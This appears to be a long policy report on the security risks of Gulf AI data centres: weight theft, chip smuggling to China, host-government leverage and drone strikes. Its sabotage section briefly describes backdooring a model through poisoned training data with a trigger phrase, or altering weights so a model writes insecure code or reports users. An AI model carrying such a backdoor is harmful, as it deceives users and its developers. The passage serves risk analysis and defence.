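A second employee, Ali Alzabarah, never stood trial. Prosecutors allege that he also looked up users' email addresses, phone numbers and other details for Saudi officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, he left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and resigned by email on the way. He soon had a job in Saudi Arabia through which prosecutors say he kept working for the kingdom.

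Abouammo worked in San Francisco, so keeping operations at home did not protect Twitter's users, but location did affect what the FBI could do afterwards. It could interview and arrest Abouammo because he had stayed in the country, but it could not reach Alzabarah, who had flown to Saudi Arabia. An employee in the same position at a data centre in Riyadh would already be out of the FBI's reach.

The case is better evidence about the theft of user data than about the theft of model weights. Both men had working logins to a system that many employees used, and a few phone numbers can be written down by hand. Stealing weights would probably take several accomplices or much better access. But the bribes totalled only $242,000, far less than the cost of training a model.

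### Why keeping training at home is not enough

Some proposals would keep the most advanced training in the United States and let companies run the finished models elsewhere. This would protect training data, research code and unreleased models, which can be the most dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that companies keep internal versions without safety restrictions, including some that researchers have trained to misbehave so they can study them.

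Running models abroad exposes them to theft, since inference normally requires a full copy of the weights at the site. Encryption can reduce this risk, but the chips still have to work with the weights. Each new site also has to be guarded, and Anthropic says protecting weights is getting harder partly because computing capacity is being added at providers with uneven security.

A model that is safe to offer to the public may still be dangerous if its weights are stolen. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is publicly available but has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. Fable 5 has more filters to block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with hacking. Someone who stole its weights from a foreign data centre could run the model without those filters and would then have the capabilities of Mythos 5.

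A company can avoid this by serving Gulf customers from Europe, with a slightly longer delay, or by running only older models in the region. Either choice would make a site like Stargate UAE less useful to its customers and its host, and the first would leave it without a model to run.

### Sabotage and tampering

Theft leaves the original model working, so unusual traffic may be the only sign the developer can notice. Crude sabotage, such as disabling the cooling, is obvious because the chips overheat and shut down within minutes. The company loses time and perhaps equipment, but it can restore the model from a copy elsewhere.

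Tampering can be as hard to notice as theft and do more harm. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists covert surveillance and manipulation of AI systems as risks of foreign sites. An attacker could change the weights or the software around them so that the model wrote insecure code for one customer, or reported users who asked about a banned opposition group, while giving everyone else normal answers. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, set a precedent in another field by damaging centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

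Sabotage of a model's weights is easier to detect if the developer has a clean original. It can compute a short digital fingerprint of the original at home and compare it with one from the foreign site, because changing even a single weight changes the fingerprint. This check does not cover the surrounding software, and altered hardware at the site could send back the expected fingerprint even if the weights had been changed.

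Tampering is harder to detect during training because there is no clean original to compare the model with. An attacker who added altered examples to the training data could make the model behave differently whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase, and the developer's tests might never include that phrase. An attacker could also introduce small errors that made the model worse, which engineers might mistake for ordinary hardware faults. Keeping training in the developer's home country therefore helps more against tampering than against theft.

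RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights. Some of the measures, such as vetting staff and equipment, also make sabotage harder, but a company that reached SL4 could still be vulnerable to it.

### Whether models are safer at home

If a foreign intelligence service can already steal a model stored in Texas, moving it to Abu Dhabi may not add much risk. A good deal of evidence supports this view, including two incidents that did not depend on where the data centres were. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. OpenAI did not report this to the authorities because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model, but not its weights, for about two weeks.

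There also appears to be no public case of a government stealing a frontier model from a data centre abroad. This is only mildly reassuring, since state hackers often go undetected for years. Government experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A company's security practices probably affect its vulnerability to network attacks more than its location does. A careless company in Virginia may be an easier target than a careful one in Abu Dhabi. But good practices offer less protection against a host government that can pressure staff and enter the building, and this risk adds to the others.

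Hosting a model at a foreign site adds more to the risk of theft when the model is well secured elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 30 per cent chance per year of being stolen from American sites and an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen from a site in the Gulf. The combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 per cent, so the Gulf site makes a fairly small difference. If better security cut the American risk to 2 per cent, the Gulf site would raise the total from 2 to about 12 per cent.

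Building data centres in non-democratic countries may also limit how far security can improve. RAND expects that companies will need help from the national security community to reach SL5. In the United States, they could ask the NSA or the FBI. In the Gulf, they would need the cooperation of the host's own security services, which are among the attackers that SL5 would have to stop.

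## Diversion of chips and computing power to China

China can benefit from a data centre abroad even if nobody steals a model from it. Chinese AI developers are short of chips, and they can get more by smuggling them into China or by renting chips in other countries. A Chinese company can also learn from a foreign partner that has worked with American companies.

### Three routes and how US law treats them

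| Route | What China gains | Position under US law in December 2026 | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips | Hardware that Chinese users control for as long as it works | Illegal without a licence | Moderate, because shipments and purchases leave records |
| Renting chips abroad | Computing time, and any model trained with it | Mostly legal until November 2026; significant amounts now need a licence | Low, because often only the operator knows the customer |
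| Learning from partners | Skills and designs that Chinese companies can reuse | Controlled technical data needs a licence, but general expertise does not | Very low |

American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale, so a company in Malaysia that sends one on to China breaks the same rules as a seller in California would. Chinese law does not forbid the trade, and dozens of resellers there have advertised banned chips fairly openly. Buyers may pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for a chip that the US government cannot switch off and that a military laboratory can use without revealing its work to a foreign cloud company.

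A company that rents chips needs only an internet connection to use them. It uploads its data, trains a model, and downloads the finished weights to run on chips in China. The data centre operator can cut off access at any time, but the company keeps any weights it has already downloaded. Renting is therefore nearly as useful as smuggling chips for a commercial developer, though less suitable for secret military work.

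Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that she worried more about cloud access than about smuggling, which she thought inspections could manage fairly well. At the time, even American cloud companies were not required to find out in any depth who was using their chips. Chinese customers can also hide behind shell companies. Egan pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had made many for Huawei because a shell company placed the order.

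Know-how is the hardest to control. US rules can treat showing a controlled technical document to a foreign colleague as an export, but they do not cover published research or the general experience an engineer takes to the next job. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models.

The value of this knowledge depends on what the partner sees. A company that builds data centres learns about power, cooling and cabling, which Chinese companies already understand well. Training methods would be much more valuable, but the partner would see few of them at a Gulf site that only runs trained models.

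### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could be China's main source of AI computing power or only a useful supplement to other sources.

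The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowers this number to account for claims that may be false and raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of resellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, which gives about 700,000.

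The result depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. ChinaTalk, building on work by CNAS, had earlier estimated about 450,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS.

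Public records show only a tiny part of the trade in restricted chips, in which the biggest alleged schemes involve billions of dollars. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, usually as part of larger contracts.

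### Megaspeed's missing chips

The best-known case centres on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware, it grew out of an offshore unit set up in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Under the executive Alice Huang, Megaspeed committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of these may have been in storage or awaiting installation. Under Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 could have gone to China.

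US prosecutors first publicly tied Megaspeed to smuggling in December 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers containing Nvidia chips, used his own companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. They say some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military.

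The charges extend a March 2026 case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men. That case concerns $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors explicitly stated in the March indictment that $510 million worth reached China. They now also allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 8,000 chips.

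In its April estimate, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro case as separate. The new charges suggest that they overlap, so some servers may have been counted twice. Correcting for this could slightly lower the total of known allegations, but the estimate depends much more on the guess about undetected smuggling.

### What officials knew, and what is still alleged

American officials suspected Megaspeed long before they acted publicly. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

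Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 and that Commerce later paused its work. Stanciuc (2026) links the two events in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. But the newspaper's sources also said that the Justice Department had asked for the pause, according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), so the lawyer's approach may not have caused it. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

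Singapore asked the US government for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Investigators in one country may therefore struggle to trace chips through another, even when both governments want them traced.

The rule blacklisting Megaspeed, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any chips were diverted to China. The criminal charges allege that diversion took place, but no court has tested them. Liaw pleaded not guilty to the original charges and is awaiting trial, while Shao and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker in the March case, signed a plea agreement in September.

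Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). He told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several buyers down the chain. He has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who some US officials believe had links to Chinese intelligence (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The relationship matters to chip diversion only if it made Nvidia slower to act on warning signs about a large customer.

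### G42's ties to China

The Megaspeed case is of little use for judging the risk of diversion in the Gulf, because Megaspeed had Chinese origins and owned its servers, while OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. G42's record is a better starting point.

G42 previously worked closely with Chinese technology companies. It used Huawei equipment, ran Covid testing with the Chinese genetics company BGI, and held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42 because of such ties. G42 denied the committee's allegations.

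By then G42 had already begun to cut its ties with China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested in G42 two months later, under an agreement that included security commitments and was backed by the US and UAE governments.

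G42's divestment may not have ended Abu Dhabi's ownership of the Chinese shares. Lunate, another investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, reportedly took over the fund that had held them. Owning shares in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to chips, so this is evidence of a continuing relationship but not of diversion. Because G42 is a private company, outsiders have few ways to check how thoroughly it has removed Chinese equipment.

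There appears to be no public case of G42 or Humain passing American AI chips to China. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes no Gulf data centre, and the shipments that C4ADS traced took other routes. This is only mildly reassuring, because Washington did not approve the first large shipments to G42 and Humain until November 2025, so the Gulf had few chips to divert during the period those studies cover.

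Washington relaxed its export rules in July 2026, which Hancock says gave approved Emirati organisations greater access to Nvidia chips. This suggests that Washington now trusts the UAE more, but it also wants the Gulf as a customer, so its decision reflects commercial interests as well as security.

Georgia Adamson of CSIS visited a data centre in the UAE and described its security controls as robust in many ways. She told The Cipher Brief that many of the country's data centres do not admit Chinese nationals. Such a ban makes it harder to steal or tamper with equipment, but it does not stop a customer in Shanghai from connecting remotely through a shell company.

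Saudi Arabia also has deep ties to China, which is the largest trading partner of both Gulf states. Humain plans to own and run some of its sites, which would then have no American operator to check who uses them.

### What China could gain from a 1-gigawatt site

At Humain's ratio of chips to electricity, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE could run about 320,000 Nvidia chips, with the computing power of about 800,000 H100s. The table shows what China would gain from a share of these chips. For comparison, Huawei had sold about 900,000 Ascend 910Cs, its main AI chip at the time, by March 2026, with the combined computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. The last column shows how long the diverted chips would take, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's safety law.

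| Share diverted | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 910C sales | Time to train at California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,200 | 8,000 | 1% | About a year |
| 5% | 16,000 | 40,000 | 6% | About 10 weeks |
| 20% | 64,000 | 160,000 | 23% | About 18 days |

Diverting 1 per cent of the site's computing power to China would hardly affect the balance between the two countries. It would give China about as much as a few days of smuggling at the average rate of 2025, when smugglers moved an estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents. With 5 per cent, a single Chinese developer could train a large model in a few months. With 20 per cent, China would gain about twice the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

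For the whole 5-gigawatt campus, each number would be five times as large. A 20 per cent share would then exceed all of Huawei's 910C sales to March 2026. However, Chinese production is growing, so the same number of chips will be a smaller share of China's supply by the time the campus is complete.

A smuggled chip might work for four years, so renting 5 per cent of the site for one year would provide only about a quarter as much computing as stealing 5 per cent of its chips. The table does not account for this difference.

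### Why renting is the bigger risk in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that it is easy to check whether the chips are still there. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could deal with diversion. The size of modern equipment supports this view, as Nvidia sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72 that weigh well over a tonne and need liquid cooling. To steal 5 per cent of Stargate UAE's chips, smugglers would have to remove more than 220 racks, and OpenAI and Oracle would see them go offline.

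Chips are easier to divert before they are installed. Smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly sent servers to China and then used replicas to pass American inspections, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who only counts boxes could miss this, but replicas would be much harder to pass off in a working data centre because they cannot run customers' jobs. Large-scale smuggling from an American-run campus is therefore unlikely, though chips that a Gulf company buys and stores itself are at greater risk.

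None of this prevents a Chinese company from renting the chips. It could use a twentieth of the site while every rack stayed in place and passed inspection. At the Carnegie model's rental price of about $5,100 per chip per month, those 16,000 chips would cost almost $1 billion a year. An operator would surely look into a new customer that large, but it might not notice that ten smaller customers in different countries were all working for the same Chinese developer.

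American operators have good reason to check who their customers are, since they could lose their business with the US government if they served a barred one. A Gulf operator also risks losing future chips, but it may have closer commercial ties to China and answers first to its own government. The risk of remote diversion therefore depends largely on how much of the capacity Gulf companies rent out themselves.

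## The host state's leverage over companies and governments

A host government can threaten to limit or cut off a foreign data centre unless the company using it, or that company's home government, makes a concession. It can gain this way without stealing a model or helping China get chips. No Gulf government appears to have done this to an AI data centre, so estimates of how much the leverage is worth rely on host countries' laws, the history of other industries and rough calculation.

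### Means of pressure, from mild to severe

| Measure | What the government would do | How the company could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and visas | Delay residence permits, building approvals or customs clearance for spare parts | Within weeks, once the government relents |
| Power supply | Reduce or interrupt the electricity | Within days, once the power is back |
| Legal demands | Order the company to hand over user data or let officials into its systems | It cannot take back data it has handed over |
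| Forced local partnership | Make the company share ownership, profits or chips with a local firm | Only by renegotiating |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the operating licence or cut the power for good | By building elsewhere, in about two years |
| Seizure | Take over the building and equipment | By building elsewhere and buying new chips |

The milder measures are more likely, because a government can deny or withdraw them. Nearly 90 per cent of people in the UAE are expatriates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026), so almost any operator there depends on residence permits. Governments also tend to prefer measures that do them little harm. When Canada criticised the arrest of Saudi activists in August 2018, Riyadh expelled the Canadian ambassador, froze new trade and recalled thousands of students, but it kept selling Canada oil.

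A partial power cut could cost the company a lot of money and still look like a technical fault. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site running at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site would earn nearly $2 billion a month, and cutting its power by a tenth for a month would cost the company almost $200 million. The utility could blame maintenance or summer demand.

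They also point out that a host can make cloud providers work with local partners, and that governments find it easier to negotiate with a company that has already invested in the country. Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi already has a local partner, G42, which is building it. The host government might instead demand higher rent or ask for more of the chips to be reserved for Emirati customers.

### Data demands and property rights in the UAE

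The UAE's main data protection law, in force since January 2022, does not cover government data or personal data held by security and judicial authorities, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Allows Cross Border Data Flows of Personal Data*. The law therefore puts few limits on what a security agency does with a chatbot user's conversations once the agency has them.

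Two financial free zones, the DIFC in Dubai and ADGM in Abu Dhabi, have their own data protection rules and regulators, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*. They also have their own English-language courts, so a foreign company may prefer to sign its contracts there. But federal criminal law still applies in both zones.

The UAE has threatened a shutdown before to gain access to data. In August 2010 its telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web services in October, because the company sent encrypted data to servers abroad that Emirati authorities could not reach. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied with its rules. Neither side disclosed what had changed, but the UAE seems to have won some concession through the threat alone. US law might also forbid an American company to comply with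 a similar demand for chatbot data.

A foreign investor's usual legal protection against seizure is an investment treaty. OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* notes that these treaties can let the investor take a dispute with the host government to international arbitration. The UAE has signed more than 100, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Protection and Promotion of Investments*. The United States had no such treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia when companies signed the 2025 deals, so an American company would have to rely on its contract or invest through a subsidiary in a country that had one. Arbitration takes years and usually ends in a payment, so it would do little for a company that urgently needed its computing power back.

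### Saudi Arabia's proposed data embassies

Saudi Arabia has offered to limit its own legal powers over foreign data. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create "data embassies". These are data centres, or separate parts of them, where another country's law governs the data. Summaries by the law firms CMS (*Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, 2025) and Al Tamimi (*Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025) describe three types.

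| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data it holds | A foreign government's | A foreign operator's | Customers of a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Governing law | The foreign government's | That of the foreign government backing the operator | That of the customer's home country |
| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Required | Required | Not required |
| Immunity for staff and premises | Yes, within agreed limits | Unclear | None |
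| Time to leave after termination | Set in the treaty | Set in the treaty | 120 days or longer |

The Saudi regulator, CST (2025), says extended and virtual hubs are meant for large AI and cloud companies. In a virtual hub, for example, a French customer's files would fall under French law, and Saudi authorities would help enforce French court orders.

The draft Saudi law gives much weaker protection than the ban on state intrusion that Computer Weekly reported. Saudi authorities could enter a private hub in an emergency. They could also act against a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting the data might harm the kingdom or interfere in another country's affairs. According to Out-Law's *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or if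 diplomatic relations broke down. A company could therefore lose its legal protection in the kind of dispute where it would need it.

A notice period of 120 days is long enough to copy a customer's files or a model's weights, but not to replace the computing power. If a new site took 24 months to build, a company that started construction on the day it received notice would go without that capacity for about 20 months.

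Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in a data embassy in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. Both countries are democracies in the EU and NATO, so their arrangement is weak evidence of how a Saudi hub would fare in a serious dispute. The Saudi law may also never take effect. The kingdom had not enacted it about a year after the consultation, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

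### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why contracts between companies and host governments often don't last, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, it can choose another country, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it cannot move the investment. By then the project is no longer a gamble, and local officials and engineers have learned how the business works. The government can demand higher taxes or part-ownership, and the company will usually agree as long as staying is more profitable than leaving.

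Figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a host's position could improve. Before construction, the UAE's advantage over the United States is about $350 million for a 100-megawatt site, so the Emirati government cannot demand more than that. Once the site is running, a company that left would wait about two years for a new one, and the delay would cost it roughly $550 million a year, or $1.1 billion in total. The government could then demand up to about $1.45 billion, about four times as much as before. The limit would be higher if the company could not take its chips with it.

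Unlike an oil company, an AI company has to make most of its investment again every three to six years, when owners replace the chips and other computing equipment that account for most of a data centre's cost. Each time, the company can put the new chips in another country, which would leave a government that had treated it badly with a building and a power connection.

The American side may currently have more leverage at Stargate UAE. G42 is putting up the buildings, which would be worth much less without tenants, and OpenAI had not yet signed a lease there by the end of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If so, OpenAI could still walk away at little cost. The lease claim needs confirmation, though, because the Service seems to confuse the campus with an Amazon site that Iran damaged.

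### The takeover of Aramco

The history of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, fits Vernon's theory well. In 1933 Saudi Arabia was poor and nobody knew whether it had much oil, so Standard Oil of California obtained a 60-year concession on generous terms. The company struck oil in commercial quantities in 1938. In 1950 the king secured half the profits. The government bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974, and completed the purchase in 1980. The American partners received compensation and went on buying Saudi oil and providing technical services.

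A Gulf government could take over a data centre in the same way, by increasing its share every few years without openly breaking with the American companies. They would probably accept each step, as Aramco's owners did, because they would still be making money.

A government that took over a data centre would gain less than Saudi Arabia did by taking over Aramco. Oil keeps in the ground for decades, and Saudi Arabia could sell it to almost any country. By 1980 Aramco had trained thousands of Saudis to run the business. The chips in a data centre lose value every year, and the government would still depend on American companies for replacements.

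A government that seized the chips could still run open-weight models on them or rent them to Chinese developers, but it would have trouble getting spare parts and software updates. It would not get the American company's own models if the company had enough warning to delete them. Any models it did get would need frequent updates to stay competitive, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. Seizure would therefore mainly make sense for a government that expected to lose access to American technology anyway.

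### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that networks shared by many countries tend to run through a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it against others. It can monitor what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The US government obtained payment data from it after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

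A data centre is a weak chokepoint as long as its users can get computing power elsewhere. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* similarly argues that, unlike oil, computing power has no single place where a country can capture it, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centres. American companies design nearly all the leading chips outside China, so by Farrell and Newman's reasoning the United States has a stronger chokepoint than the UAE.

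The panopticon effect, in which a state uses its control of infrastructure to gather information, is a more realistic source of power for the UAE than shutting down data centres. If Stargate UAE came to serve much of the Middle East, Africa and South Asia, the Emirati government could demand data about people in dozens of countries.

The Gulf could become a stronger chokepoint if it hosted more of the world's AI capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the position of oil exporters in OPEC, and think even a single-digit percentage of global supply could do real harm if a government could credibly take it offline. One gigawatt would have been about 5 per cent of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. By 2030, when AI data centres are likely to use more than 100 gigawatts, one gigawatt would be less than 1 per cent, and the whole 5-gigawatt campus would be just under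 5 per cent.

Brookings compares the danger to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, although it does not expect data centres to become as concentrated. A country with enough electricity can also build a data centre in about two years, much less time than it takes to build a new chip industry.

### What losing a 1-gigawatt site would cost

If the UAE permanently shut down a 1-gigawatt site earning nearly $2 billion a month, and a replacement in the United States took 24 months, the company would lose almost $48 billion in revenue. The new site would then need about a year to reach full capacity. If capacity rose steadily over that year, the company would lose roughly another $12 billion, for a total of about $60 billion.

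This is an upper estimate, because rents for the old chips would have fallen during those years and the company would save on electricity and staff. It also assumes that the company finds a one-gigawatt power connection in a state that welcomes data centres. If the government seized the site, the owner of the equipment would lose the equipment too. At 70 to 80 per cent of Stargate UAE's planned cost, it would be worth $21 billion to $24 billion when new.

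A large company could avoid much of the loss by moving work to its other sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, which would leave spare capacity at those sites. The table applies that figure to four hypothetical companies that each lose 1 gigawatt, on the assumption that their remaining chips can be busy at most 90 per cent of the time.

| Company's total capacity | Share it loses | How busy its other chips must be to do all the work | Work it has to drop |
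|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 5% | 74% | None |
| 10 GW | 10% | 78% | None |
| 4 GW | 25% | 93% | About 4% |
| 2 GW | 50% | 140% | About 36% |

A company that loses 50 per cent of its computing power has to drop about nine times as much work as one that loses 25 per cent. A company with half its computing power in Abu Dhabi would be under great pressure to give in to the government, while one with a twentieth there might barely inconvenience its customers by refusing. Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, probably had around 5 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and could just about have absorbed the loss.

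Real companies would have somewhat less room than the table suggests, because many chips are idle only at night or at weekends, and some customers' data may not be allowed to leave the country.

The loss would be smaller for the United States as a whole, because one gigawatt was under 7 per cent of American AI capacity at the start of 2026. At the rate of progress CNAS cites, losing that much would set American developers back by a little over three weeks.

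### What the Gulf states need from the United States

The Gulf states depend on American chips, the software that runs on those chips, and access to new models. Huawei could not replace the chips at a site like Stargate UAE any time soon. CSIS describes an "asymmetric interdependence" in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand its computing power quickly, while the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies. CSIS considers China a viable alternative for the Gulf states, but this seems too optimistic about Chinese chip supply before the end of the decade.

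The UAE's military dependence is more urgent. American-made THAAD missile defences helped intercept most of the Iranian projectiles aimed at the country in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the UAE cannot fully defend itself against Iran without outside help. The UAE is trying to find more suppliers. It signed a ten-year military agreement with Ukraine in March, let Israeli soldiers operate an air defence battery on its territory, and is developing a new system with South Korea.

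The United States also relies on the UAE. American forces use Al Dhafra Air Base, and the UAE supplies almost 90 per cent of the high-purity aluminium that American manufacturers use in certain defence equipment, including fighter aircraft. It has also helped the United States put financial pressure on Iran. In a serious dispute, the UAE could threaten any of these, as well as its investments in America, without interfering with the data centres.

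Past disputes suggest that American pressure works when the UAE has no other supplier. In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy up to 50 American F-35 fighter jets. The Biden administration paused the sale for review, partly because of the country's ties to China. The UAE withdrew later that year and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France in December. But G42 gave up Chinese hardware when its access to American chips was at stake, because no other country sold chips as good.

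### A short dispute and a long one

In a dispute lasting days or weeks, the host would have more leverage than the company. Closing a 1-gigawatt site for a month would cost the utility about $55 million in sales at American electricity prices, while the users of the chips could lose nearly $2 billion. The host would also lose rent and tax, and Emirati ministries that relied on the site would lose service, but the chip users would still lose far more.

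The US government could not easily offset this leverage by withholding chips, because the ones already installed would keep working. Under the rule of July 2026, Emirati AI companies may also no longer need an individual licence for each purchase, so Washington would have to publicly withdraw a general permission, whereas before it could have left an application unanswered. Withholding missile interceptors would work much faster, at least while Iran remained a threat. But it would endanger American troops in the UAE, and no administration is likely to do that over a commercial dispute.

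The host's leverage would weaken over about two years. By then the company could have new capacity elsewhere, while the host's chips would be falling behind and other foreign investors would have become warier. After four years without American supplies, most of the site's equipment would be due for replacement. The United States would therefore probably win a long dispute, though a company with half its computing power in the Gulf might have to settle much sooner. The host's prospects would improve if Chinese chips became plentiful around 2030, or if construction moratoria and power shortages left American companies with nowhere to build a replacement.

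A host state can also influence American policy without an open dispute. Members of Congress have proposed restricting arms exports to the UAE until the administration certifies that the UAE is not arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies arming the group. A company with a large data centre in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to lobby against such a bill, even if no Emirati official asked it to.

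## Military attack on data centres

A hostile state can disable a data centre without the host country's help. Iran did so on 1 March 2026, when its drones hit AWS sites in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

### The strikes of March 2026

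The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries. Before sunrise the next day, Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The same morning, a drone struck near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

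The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region, along with business software. The National (2026) reported that government bodies also relied on the affected services.

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones", which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If a data centre fails, others take over its work, so the system handles a local fire or power cut well. But the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and one in Bahrain (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*).

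AWS advised customers to move to data centres in other parts of the world, but some could not do so quickly. One Emirati insurance platform first needed its regulator's approval, because local rules require insurance data to stay in the country (Jabbour, in *When data centres become targets*).

On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or surviving copies. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

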